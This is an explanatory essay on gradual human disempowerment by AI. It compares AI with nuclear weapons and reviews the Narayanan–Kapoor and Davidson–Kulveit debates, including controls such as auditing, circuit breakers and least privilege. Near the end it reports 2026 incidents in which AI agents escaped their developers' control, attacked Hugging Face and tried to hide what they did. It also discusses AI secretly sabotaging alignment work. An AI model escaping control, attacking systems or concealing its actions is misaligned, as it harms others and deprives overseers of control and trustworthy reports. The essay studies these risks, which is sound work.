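In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) quote the statement in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They also cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

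The signatories compared how much attention the dangers deserve and did not claim that they work in the same way. Their statement is also about extinction, the weakest step in the argument for gradual disempowerment. Someone could agree with the statement and still doubt that a society in which people lived comfortably but had no influence would be as bad as a nuclear war.

### How the dangers differ

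A nuclear war would begin on a particular day, and the survivors would know that something terrible had happened, but gradual disempowerment might have no such day. Nuclear weapons are also built to destroy, whereas any loss of human influence would be a side effect of something useful. When a bank automates its lending, for example, its costs fall and most borrowers get a faster answer.

Ordinary people also want AI. Campaigners for nuclear disarmament did not have to ask the public to give up something it relied on every day, but campaigners for keeping people in charge of lending, medicine or public administration might have to ask the public to accept slower and more expensive services. This probably makes AI harder to restrain than nuclear weapons, even if the danger is smaller.

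Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons depend heavily on controlling uranium and plutonium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, several of which propose controlling advanced chips in a similar way. Chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, but they are harder to detect than radioactive material. A developer can also publish a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) also contrasts fission, which needs rare materials, with AI models, which spread easily once their weights are public.

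Such controls might slow the development of powerful AI, although the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation as an approach to AI. The controls would do much less to prevent gradual disempowerment, which results from the use of AI. A country could keep every rival from getting advanced chips and still let AI systems run its own banks and ministries.

Verification has a similar limit. Joy pointed out that nuclear technology was easier to monitor because inspectors could measure radioactivity and civilian and military uses were reasonably separate. AI software changes quickly, and the same system may serve both uses. Hatz describes a more hopeful study by Mauricio Baker, who thinks the problem could become no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments concentrate on chips and develop inspection methods early. But an inspector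 who counted a bank's chips would not know whether its board could still overrule the lending system.

Deterrence requires an actor who can be deterred, such as a government that may hold back from a nuclear attack because it expects retaliation. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have adapted this idea to AI in "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal that Hatz discusses. Under this proposal, a state would hesitate to seek dominance through superintelligent AI because its rivals could attack the infrastructure it needed to do so. That threat might restrain a government in a race, but it would not restrain millions of firms and households that adopt AI for ordinary reasons. Rivalry between states could also make gradual disempowerment more likely, since a government might hand decisions to AI partly for fear of falling behind.

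The dangers also become irreversible in different ways. Governments can dismantle warheads, and South Africa gave up its entire arsenal, but nobody can undo a nuclear war. Taking work back from AI is easy at first and gradually becomes harder, so people would have many more chances to change course than in a nuclear crisis. But they might pass the point of no return with AI without noticing, whereas leaders in a nuclear crisis know roughly where it lies.

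### What happened to the nuclear forecasts

Nuclear history also offers a rough test of expert warnings about a dangerous technology. President Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975. He also thought it possible that a president in the 1970s would face 15, 20 or 25 nations with nuclear weapons.

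By 1975 there were at most seven nuclear-armed states, including Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons, and India, which had tested a device the year before. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts today's total at nine: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. That is still six fewer than the low end of the range Kennedy feared for 1975.

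This does not prove him wrong, because he was describing what might happen "unless we are successful" in talks to ban nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to a partial ban that summer, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968.

Many other forecasters shared Kennedy's pessimism. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed forecasts made since the start of the Cold War and found them persistently inaccurate and mostly too gloomy. One reason is that US intelligence analysts paid too much attention to which countries could build a bomb and too little to which wanted one. Forecasts of gradual disempowerment could go wrong in the same way if they assume that institutions will hand over to AI every task it can do.

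*Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The nuclear specialists could learn from decades of weapons programmes, whereas nobody has yet seen a society lose its influence to AI.

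People disagree about how much credit the NPT deserves for the small number of nuclear states. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the case in the treaty's favour. In its first 50 years, only North Korea withdrew, and no country produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Inspections give governments better information about one another and make cheating riskier.

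Countries with no interest in the bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so a simple comparison of members with non-members exaggerates what the treaty achieved. Researchers have tried to separate its effect from other causes, such as access to sensitive technology and rivalries with neighbours, but a companion article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, asks whether the data can answer the question. American promises to defend allies also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build bombs. The treaty probably made restraint easier to maintain, but it can't explain all of the difference between Kennedy's fears and what happened.

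In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Hatz reports that, according to Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their account, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and both stood to gain from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. This suggests that governments will agree to limits on AI only when they see their own control at risk, which may be late if the loss is gradual and comfortable.

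The restraint was also incomplete. SIPRI estimates that 12,187 warheads existed in January 2026. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February, and in May the NPT's members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, describes efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons as "relatively successful" but examines South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as possible future nuclear states.

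Sceptics can reasonably cite this history as a reason to discount expert alarm about AI. Those who are worried can reply that alarm about nuclear weapons helped bring about the restraint. Both are partly right, but that restraint required agreement among a few dozen governments that could have built a bomb, while almost every firm, ministry and household can adopt AI.

### Petrov's decision

On at least one occasion, restraint may have depended on a single officer. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Relations were tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that month. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and they would have had only minutes to respond.

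He reported the alarm as false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

Petrov had influence because the Soviet military needed a person to interpret the warning. If he had been expected to approve whatever the computer reported, or if the warning had triggered an automatic response, his doubts would have made no difference. People could lose this kind of influence as institutions hand over decisions to AI.

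The incident is easy to exaggerate. Even if Petrov had reported the alarm as genuine, the Soviet leadership might have waited for confirmation. A better system that compared satellite and radar data might have rejected the alarm without him. Another officer might have passed it on as genuine. Petrov could correct the machine because he had independent reasons to doubt it and the authority to act on them. Someone on duty in his place without either would have been little protection.

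### How researchers use the comparison

AI companies and official bodies have also drawn on nuclear history. In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI proposed restraining the most advanced AI through an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The following year a US congressional commission called for the US to try to win the AI race with a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

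Researchers still use the comparison. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper from June, takes nuclear arms control as its main guide to military AI. It justifies this partly by the scale of the danger and partly by noting that AI researchers already share some understanding of nuclear deterrence. That familiarity makes the paper easier to follow, but it isn't evidence that the two problems are alike.

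Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear weapons differ. It provides concepts for thinking about rivalry between states, examples of policies that failed, and proof that governments have seriously considered radical proposals such as the Baruch Plan. But the four areas into which Hatz sorts the 43 works do not include the slow loss of human influence. They are the early development of powerful technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

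The regulation of nuclear power may be the closest match, because people want electricity much as they want what AI offers. Some of the works Hatz reviews recommend requiring AI developers, like nuclear operators, to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set limit. Such a rule could prevent accidents, but an AI system that never failed would pass easily, and its reliability would give institutions another reason to stop employing people.

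A familiar comparison can also narrow people's thinking. *Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) argues that American nuclear experts shared a single view of how weapons spread, which limited the new policies they could imagine. If policymakers think of AI mainly as a weapon, they may focus on foreign rivals and terrorists and neglect changes in their own tax offices, courts and banks.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

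Critics also object that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and examines, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee took a milder position. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but did not rule out catastrophe.

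Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned participants to one of four groups. One read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

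Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

If such headlines distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed, with p-values adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

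| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
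| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests that existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third study, the change was slightly in the opposite direction. Participants in every group of that study also thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

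The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias, misinformation or job losses. However, they measured opinions straight after reading, and critics also worry about what happens to research money, newspaper space and legislators' time over several years. Legislators could care equally about two problems but have time to pass a bill on only one of them.

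Warnings of extinction may have the opposite weakness and fail to move people for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see how the danger relates to their own lives. They find that concern rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships or mental health. The Manifesto described a similar problem 70 years earlier, saying that "mankind" felt vague and abstract and that people hardly grasped the danger to their own children.

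Gradual disempowerment would begin with more immediate concerns, such as a lost job or a decision that nobody at the bank can explain, so people warning the public about it may do better to start with those than with a comparison to nuclear war.

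## The case that AI will spread slowly and stay under human control

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and they expect people to stay in control of it without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions shape what becomes of AI, as they did with earlier inventions. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity as an example.

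Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they think is the median outcome but give no probabilities. Their forecast extends to a world in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, and they say they don't know what comes after that. Gradual disempowerment is a claim about permanent loss, so their forecast can show that the loss is distant but not that it will never happen.

### From invention to everyday use

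Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people often treat as one. Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use of the product spreads, while firms, laws and habits adapt. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan gives an example of each: the language models behind chatbots for invention, an AI code editor for innovation, individuals making simple apps with AI for adoption, and "extreme personalization" for diffusion.

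The first stage can advance suddenly without the later ones speeding up. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but that score is weak evidence that it could prepare a legal filing, a task with no single correct answer.

Safety concerns slow the later stages wherever mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods are harder to check before use. For example, the health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. But in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs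 was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

Real-world learning is also slow. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to gather experience on real roads and could expand each trial only as far as was safe. In other industries, much of the knowledge needed is not written down, so each sector, and sometimes each firm, has to learn separately.

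The essay's main precedent is the electrification of factories, as described by the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity, and it saved factory owners little money. The gains came when they redesigned their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They could learn how to do this only by experimenting. A bank that gives each loan officer a chatbot but has not yet reorganised lending around it is at a similar early stage.

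*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a point-by-point reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, beginning with slow diffusion. The same group produced the much faster scenario *AI 2027*. One weakness of the slow-diffusion thesis is that people can use AI at work even when their institutions are cautious about it. A loan officer can consult a chatbot long before her bank approves one, and a list of official systems would not include it. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to claims of rapid uptake by counting hours of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

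AI has improved faster than it has changed society. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania grants that people who predicted rapid improvements in AI were right, and says this makes the lack of disruptive change even more puzzling.

Electrification is better evidence about timing than about control, because motors replaced muscle while people still decided what the factory made. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that brain power took over when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what role brain power will have once machines replace that too. Electrification took decades, but it was also permanent for practical purposes, since no large manufacturer could now go back to steam.

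### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They deny that AI systems must therefore gain power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, and they don't think it is in any useful sense more intelligent than people working with its help.

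On this account, people would lose control only if AI's growing capability gave it power and that power then escaped human control. Researchers who fear superintelligence usually doubt they can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, hoping that a very powerful system would still act as people wish. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the system from gaining the power. For example, a lending system might judge borrowers better than any loan officer, but it has little power if it cannot move money or change the bank's lending policy.

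This makes their disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues narrower than it first appears. They differ mainly on whether firms and ministries would hold back from giving AI systems that power.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would stay under human control, partly because organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with lesser ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. They also think that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They note that the cautious Waymo became the leading self-driving car company, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety.

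Their own essay also contains a counterexample. Social media companies neglected the safety of their recommendation algorithms, competition from TikTok made the problem worse, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference partly by how easily people can trace the harm to its source. When a car crashes, the public knows which company made it, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms have done to society.

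A gradual loss of human influence would be even harder to trace. An AI system that makes sound loans and works as the bank intends causes no accident to investigate. Testing and market pressure therefore protect people from unreliable AI, but they give a bank no reason to keep its loan officers once the system is reliable.

### What would be left for people to do

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI as it does more of the work. Factory work has already changed in this way, from manual labor to monitoring assembly lines, programming robots, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more time specifying what AI systems should do, because it is hard to state exactly what one wants, as people find when they outsource software development.

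Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy's study of truck drivers, who drive but also inspect and repair their vehicles, guard the freight, talk to customers and handle paperwork. Levy expects machines to take over motorway driving long before most of these other tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor add that automation makes a task cheaper and less valuable, so people move on to work that machines cannot yet do, including work that does not exist today.

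But AI might also learn to supervise. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) has yet to hear a reason why AI could not do anything a person can, including managing other AI systems. Companies could pay people to be recorded doing a task, then train the next model on the recordings.

A bank might still want a person in charge so that somebody is answerable for bad loans. That is a good reason to keep some people, but one executive can answer for a system that has replaced a thousand loan officers. A few well-paid supervisors would not have the implicit influence that those loan officers had.

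### The controls

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. One is alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI system. The other is human approval of every action, which removes most of the benefit of automation. Under the second approach, either the reviewer approves everything without thinking, like the loan officer with four minutes for each file, or the firm loses out to a less careful rival. They prefer a range of methods from engineering and computer security, and the table shows how these apply to the bank.

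| Control | How it works | How the bank might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | People assess the system before use and at intervals afterwards | Staff re-examine a random sample of last month's decisions |
| Monitoring | People step in when the system behaves unexpectedly | A manager gets an alert if refusals in one town double |
| Fail-safes | A malfunctioning system falls back on a safe rule | Applications go to a loan officer |
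| Circuit breakers | Activity stops automatically at a set limit | Lending stops if the day's total is too high |
| Least privilege | The system has only the access its task requires | It can read an application but cannot transfer money |
| Reversible actions | People can undo what the system does | The bank holds each payment for a day |

These controls can limit the damage even if a system is misaligned. They work best when the bank has decided in advance what counts as a malfunction, and a slow decline in the public's influence over banks would not trigger any of them.

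### Supervising a faster and better-informed system

A system that is faster than its supervisor poses a different problem from one that knows more. Narayanan and Kapoor think speed doesn't matter for most work. Where it is essential, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people control the whole system. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, markets adopted new circuit breakers. Such methods partly address Norbert Wiener's worry that human criticism of a fast machine would come too late.

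Reviewing a sample of an AI system's decisions also helps people oversee it. Suppose a bank's system decides 10,000 applications a day, and ten loan officers each review 32 of them, at 15 minutes a file, for a total of 320, or 3.2%. If 5% of all decisions are wrong, the sample will contain about 16 mistakes a day, enough to reveal a problem. But if the system makes one disastrous decision a day, the officers have only a 3.2% chance of reviewing it, and on average it will take them about 31 days to find one.

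All this assumes that the officers can recognise a mistake. If the system refuses a bakery because of a pattern in two million other accounts, an officer who has only the bakery's file cannot tell whether the refusal is sensible. Stanislav Petrov could doubt the Soviet satellite warning because he had his own reasons to think it was wrong.

The bank could instead judge the system by its results. Even if nobody understood the system's reasoning, the bank could check two years later which borrowers had failed to repay. However, it would not find out which rejected applicants would have repaid, so it might not notice if the system was turning away good businesses.

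Narayanan and Kapoor answer that supervisors will have AI to help them. For example, simpler and more reliable systems could oversee more capable ones, and systems could refer uncertain cases to a person. This could work well, but the supervisor would depend on the overseeing system and need enough skill to notice when it was wrong, and that skill may fade with disuse.

Their optimism also rests on the expectation that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI became much better at forecasting, supervisors would have good reason to defer to it, and if it could talk them into anything, they would be no safeguard.

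Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to remain with "people and organizations". Kulveit and colleagues worry about the organisations. Even perfect supervision of the lending system, which would keep it under the bank's control, would not necessarily keep the bank responsive to its borrowers, staff and regulators.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for harm instead of trying to limit who has powerful AI. They call this resilience and borrow a definition of it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". For example, an AI model asked to write a persuasive email may have no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so email filters, safer browsers and staff training offer better protection against fraudulent emails than restrictions on the model.

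They recommend protecting the free press and fair labour markets, funding research on AI risks, building early-warning systems and protecting whistleblowers. More cautiously, they favour competition and openly released models, though they admit these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They oppose restricting access because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. Restrictions would also concentrate AI in a few companies, leaving many applications with the weaknesses of the same model.

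The journalist Derek Thompson discussed Kapoor and Narayanan's argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* in May 2026, and they replied that month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* By their account, Thompson agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly but thought that its unforeseen capabilities, including for cyber and biological attacks, justified extraordinary measures such as preventing companies from releasing some products. They replied that they had never used slow diffusion as an argument about misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. But they thought restrictions could delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months, because openly available models were close behind the most advanced ones. They argued that governments should use that time to strengthen the defences of hospitals,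 schools and power grids.

Resilience is a better response to gradual disempowerment than restriction, because a free press and fair labour markets help people correct their institutions. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to help AI spread, and they criticise public bodies for being too cautious. They deny that regulation and diffusion necessarily conflict. Still, they rely partly on institutional caution to keep the change gradual.

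### Whether people would use the time

The catastrophe thesis already assumes gradual change, so slow diffusion refutes it only if people use the time to correct course. The extra time helps because people can learn from the first industries to automate.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines all neglected safety to compete, until regulation made companies bear the cost. These cases show that competition does not have to end in disaster. But those industries still needed their workers, who could strike as well as vote.

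Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that regulation is often too slow even when a technology spreads at an ordinary pace. In their May 2026 reply, they called government efforts on resilience "underwhelming". They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and auditing. They blamed decades of accumulated procedure and too many opportunities to block decisions. One year is a short test of a forecast about decades, but the record so far does not suggest that a slow start will lead people to prepare.

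People may also not know what to prepare for. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI's capabilities are easier to predict than its effects on society. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. His 2021 forecasts about the technology were remarkably accurate, but his forecasts about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. They conclude that this unpredictability makes AI a more serious challenge for institutions.

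The original essay comes closest to the fears of Kulveit and colleagues when it lists risks to society as a whole, including growing inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy. Narayanan and Kapoor write that such risks matter far more than catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. They compare their concern to Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" risk but think the harm is unlikely to be existential. They don't defend this judgement, and the argument about slow diffusion cannot show whether it is correct.

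### What they concede and maintain in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their view of the economy as models have become more capable. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* from June 2026 and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* from August.

They have changed their minds more about safety. In September 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their developers' control, they published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. In it, they concede that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, before a model is widely used. They also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity, because its abilities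 are so uneven.

The concession about precautions weakens their original argument most. In 2025 they expected AI to stay under control mainly because of market forces. By their account, OpenAI could have used known methods to prevent its agents' attack on the software company Hugging Face, but did not. If a leading AI company neglects such measures, it is harder to trust that banks and ministries will adopt them unprompted. This fits their account of earlier industries, where companies neglected safety when others suffered the harm. They now argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

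They argue that more investment in control would achieve more than the same investment in alignment, and they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with AI's capabilities. They also argue that the incidents support their expectation of gradual change. The agents were still far from causing serious harm, and bad at hiding what they had done, when their behaviour became public, and the public reacted fiercely.

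In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that market forces would shift human work towards controlling AI, but in their 2026 essay they recommend this shift, under the heading "AI control should become a job (and a part of every job)". They say it is still unclear whether the public reaction will change how companies behave, and they treat the answer as a test of their own framework.

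## The case that ownership and obedient AI would keep people in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep much of their work. Other critics accept that AI may one day outperform people at nearly everything, but they still expect people to stay in charge, because people would own the AI systems and the systems would obey them.

AI researcher Tom Davidson makes this case at length in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he calls "very rough" and wrote after spending a couple of days with the paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks the paper's most convincing scenarios either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over the rest. Kulveit and others replied in the comments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes nearly the opposite view in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, where he treats humanity's gradual disempowerment as the default outcome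 even if developers manage to align AI with its users.

A hypothetical pension fund illustrates where they disagree. It belongs to 200,000 teachers, who elect its trustees, and it owns shares in several thousand companies. The trustees have hired AI managers to choose the investments and vote the fund's shares. One of those companies, a bank, asks its shareholders to approve a plan that would stop its human directors from overruling its AI systems. The bank expects the plan to raise profits.

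### Advisers that warn their users

Davidson argues that people with aligned AI would see disempowerment coming, because presidents and company heads could have truthful, superintelligent assistants that warn them when their actions are leading to disaster. He also suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. At the pension fund, the AI manager could explain that the bank's plan would be very hard to reverse and recommend voting against it. No trustee today has time to study every resolution at several thousand companies, so AI could give the teachers more influence than they have now.

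How reassuring this is depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit says his argument applies to systems that do what their developer wants and handle conflicts between the developer's wishes in a way that is "not egregiously bad". He accepts that it would fail if alignment meant doing what humanity as a whole would want if it knew much more and had thought for much longer. Davidson replied that even the weaker kind of alignment would leave him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

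Davidson also doubts that AI could stay partly aligned for long. Society could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, they would help build better-aligned successors, which would make further progress. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar risk of AI takeover. Carl Shulman put a similar argument to Paul Christiano in 2019. Davidson allows for a middle case, in which AI systems neither sabotage the work nor care about it, and he thinks gradual disempowerment is most worth studying in that case.

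In his main reply, Kulveit says he expects the AI systems of firms and states to follow their institutions' interests, which can differ from those of the people formally in charge. The pension fund's AI manager works for the fund, so if it is told to maximise returns, it will vote for the bank's plan and still be perfectly aligned. A teacher's own AI assistant might warn her about the plan, but it has no vote at the bank, and she has one vote among 200,000 when the fund elects its trustees.

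Davidson asks why the people at the top would not notice this and change the AI's goals. The trustees could do so by adding a sentence to the manager's instructions, but they would then have to explain lower returns to teachers who are counting on their pensions.

People may also prefer not to hear the warning. Davidson tried to build the best case against his own view. In it, customers choose AI that flatters them and their political side. Companies gradually stop offering AI that is honest about long-term dangers, because it makes the companies look bad. Governments want AI that justifies what they are already doing. A minority still wants the truth, but everyone else takes that minority's warnings as an attack. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. He argues that AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and that this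 honesty might well carry over to questions they cannot check. But political leaders already have access to good human advice and often ignore it.

### When everyone gets the same warning

Suppose every pension fund gets an honest warning about the bank's plan and believes it. If the teachers' fund owns 0.5% of the bank and votes against the plan alone, the plan passes anyway. If the fund sells its shares in protest, it gives up the extra profit and changes nothing. Two hundred funds of the same size could all reason this way and together approve a plan that none of them wanted. The funds need an agreement with each other, not better advice, because every fund already understands the problem.

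Davidson thinks agreement would not be too hard to reach, because there are few leading AI companies and states, governments can regulate companies, and AI could help the parties negotiate. He also expects the parties to deal with one another repeatedly. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, but players who expect to meet again can do better by cooperating.

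His argument against his own position faces a serious obstacle. Before one country's AI could trust another's promises, it would have to inspect the other system's code and training data. The second country might refuse, fearing that the inspector would pass its secrets to a rival. One of the paper's defenders added in the comments that the parties to a deal also have to divide the gains, often with no obviously correct way to do so.

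Agreement might matter less if people could compete without giving anything up. Davidson points out that he could let his AI systems make as much money as possible for him with no oversight. The teachers' fund could likewise let its managers trade at full speed, requiring only that the profits go to its members. A rival fund that served no human beneficiaries would have very little advantage over it.

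This is a good answer to the claim that competition must leave people with nothing. It protects the teachers' income, as long as the AI managers hand over the money when asked. It does much less to protect their influence over the bank, because a manager trying to make as much profit as possible would vote for the plan.

### Living on capital, taxes and trade

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues, in a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, that people who lose their wages need not lose their incomes. Retired people already live on savings, investments and government payments, and he says everyone could do the same in an AI economy. People would own land, businesses and shares, which they could trade with AI systems for whatever they needed.

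Davidson considers how AI systems might come to have money of their own. If they earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they do earn wages, companies can quickly make more AI systems, and competition may push their pay down to the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they still earned more than that, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people. He also sketches a way for governments to put those taxes into investments owned by every citizen.

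Other commenters pointed out that some companies earn more than their costs despite competition, reinvest the difference and build a lasting lead, and that AI systems might do the same. Governments might also find AI income as hard to tax as corporate income, since an AI-run business could pass off its own consumption as spending on production. Davidson still thought AI wages would end up close to running costs.

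In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Ian Turner asked Barnett whether people would earn as good a return on their capital as AI systems would. If not, he argued, AI systems would eventually own all the capital. Davidson answers that people would have AI managers too, so their returns should keep pace.

Equal returns would still not keep the shares of wealth constant, because people have to spend some of their income to live. In a hypothetical example, people start with 95% of all wealth and AI systems with 5%, and both earn 8% a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 8% a year, while people spend three of the eight percentage points, so theirs grows by 5%.

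| Years from the start | People's wealth, compared with the start | People's share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 95% |
| 50 | 11 times | 82% |
| 100 | 132 times | 53% |
| 200 | about 17,000 times | 6% |

In this table, people grow vastly richer, as Barnett expects, while their share shrinks towards zero, as Turner fears. The decline is slow enough that people could stop it, for example with a modest tax on wealth that AI systems own. It also depends on AI systems owning property, which the law does not now allow.

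Supporting people would cost little in a rich economy, as the earlier income example showed, but that doesn't guarantee anyone will pay for it. The cost would also be higher during the transition, when many people had already lost their jobs but output had not yet grown much.

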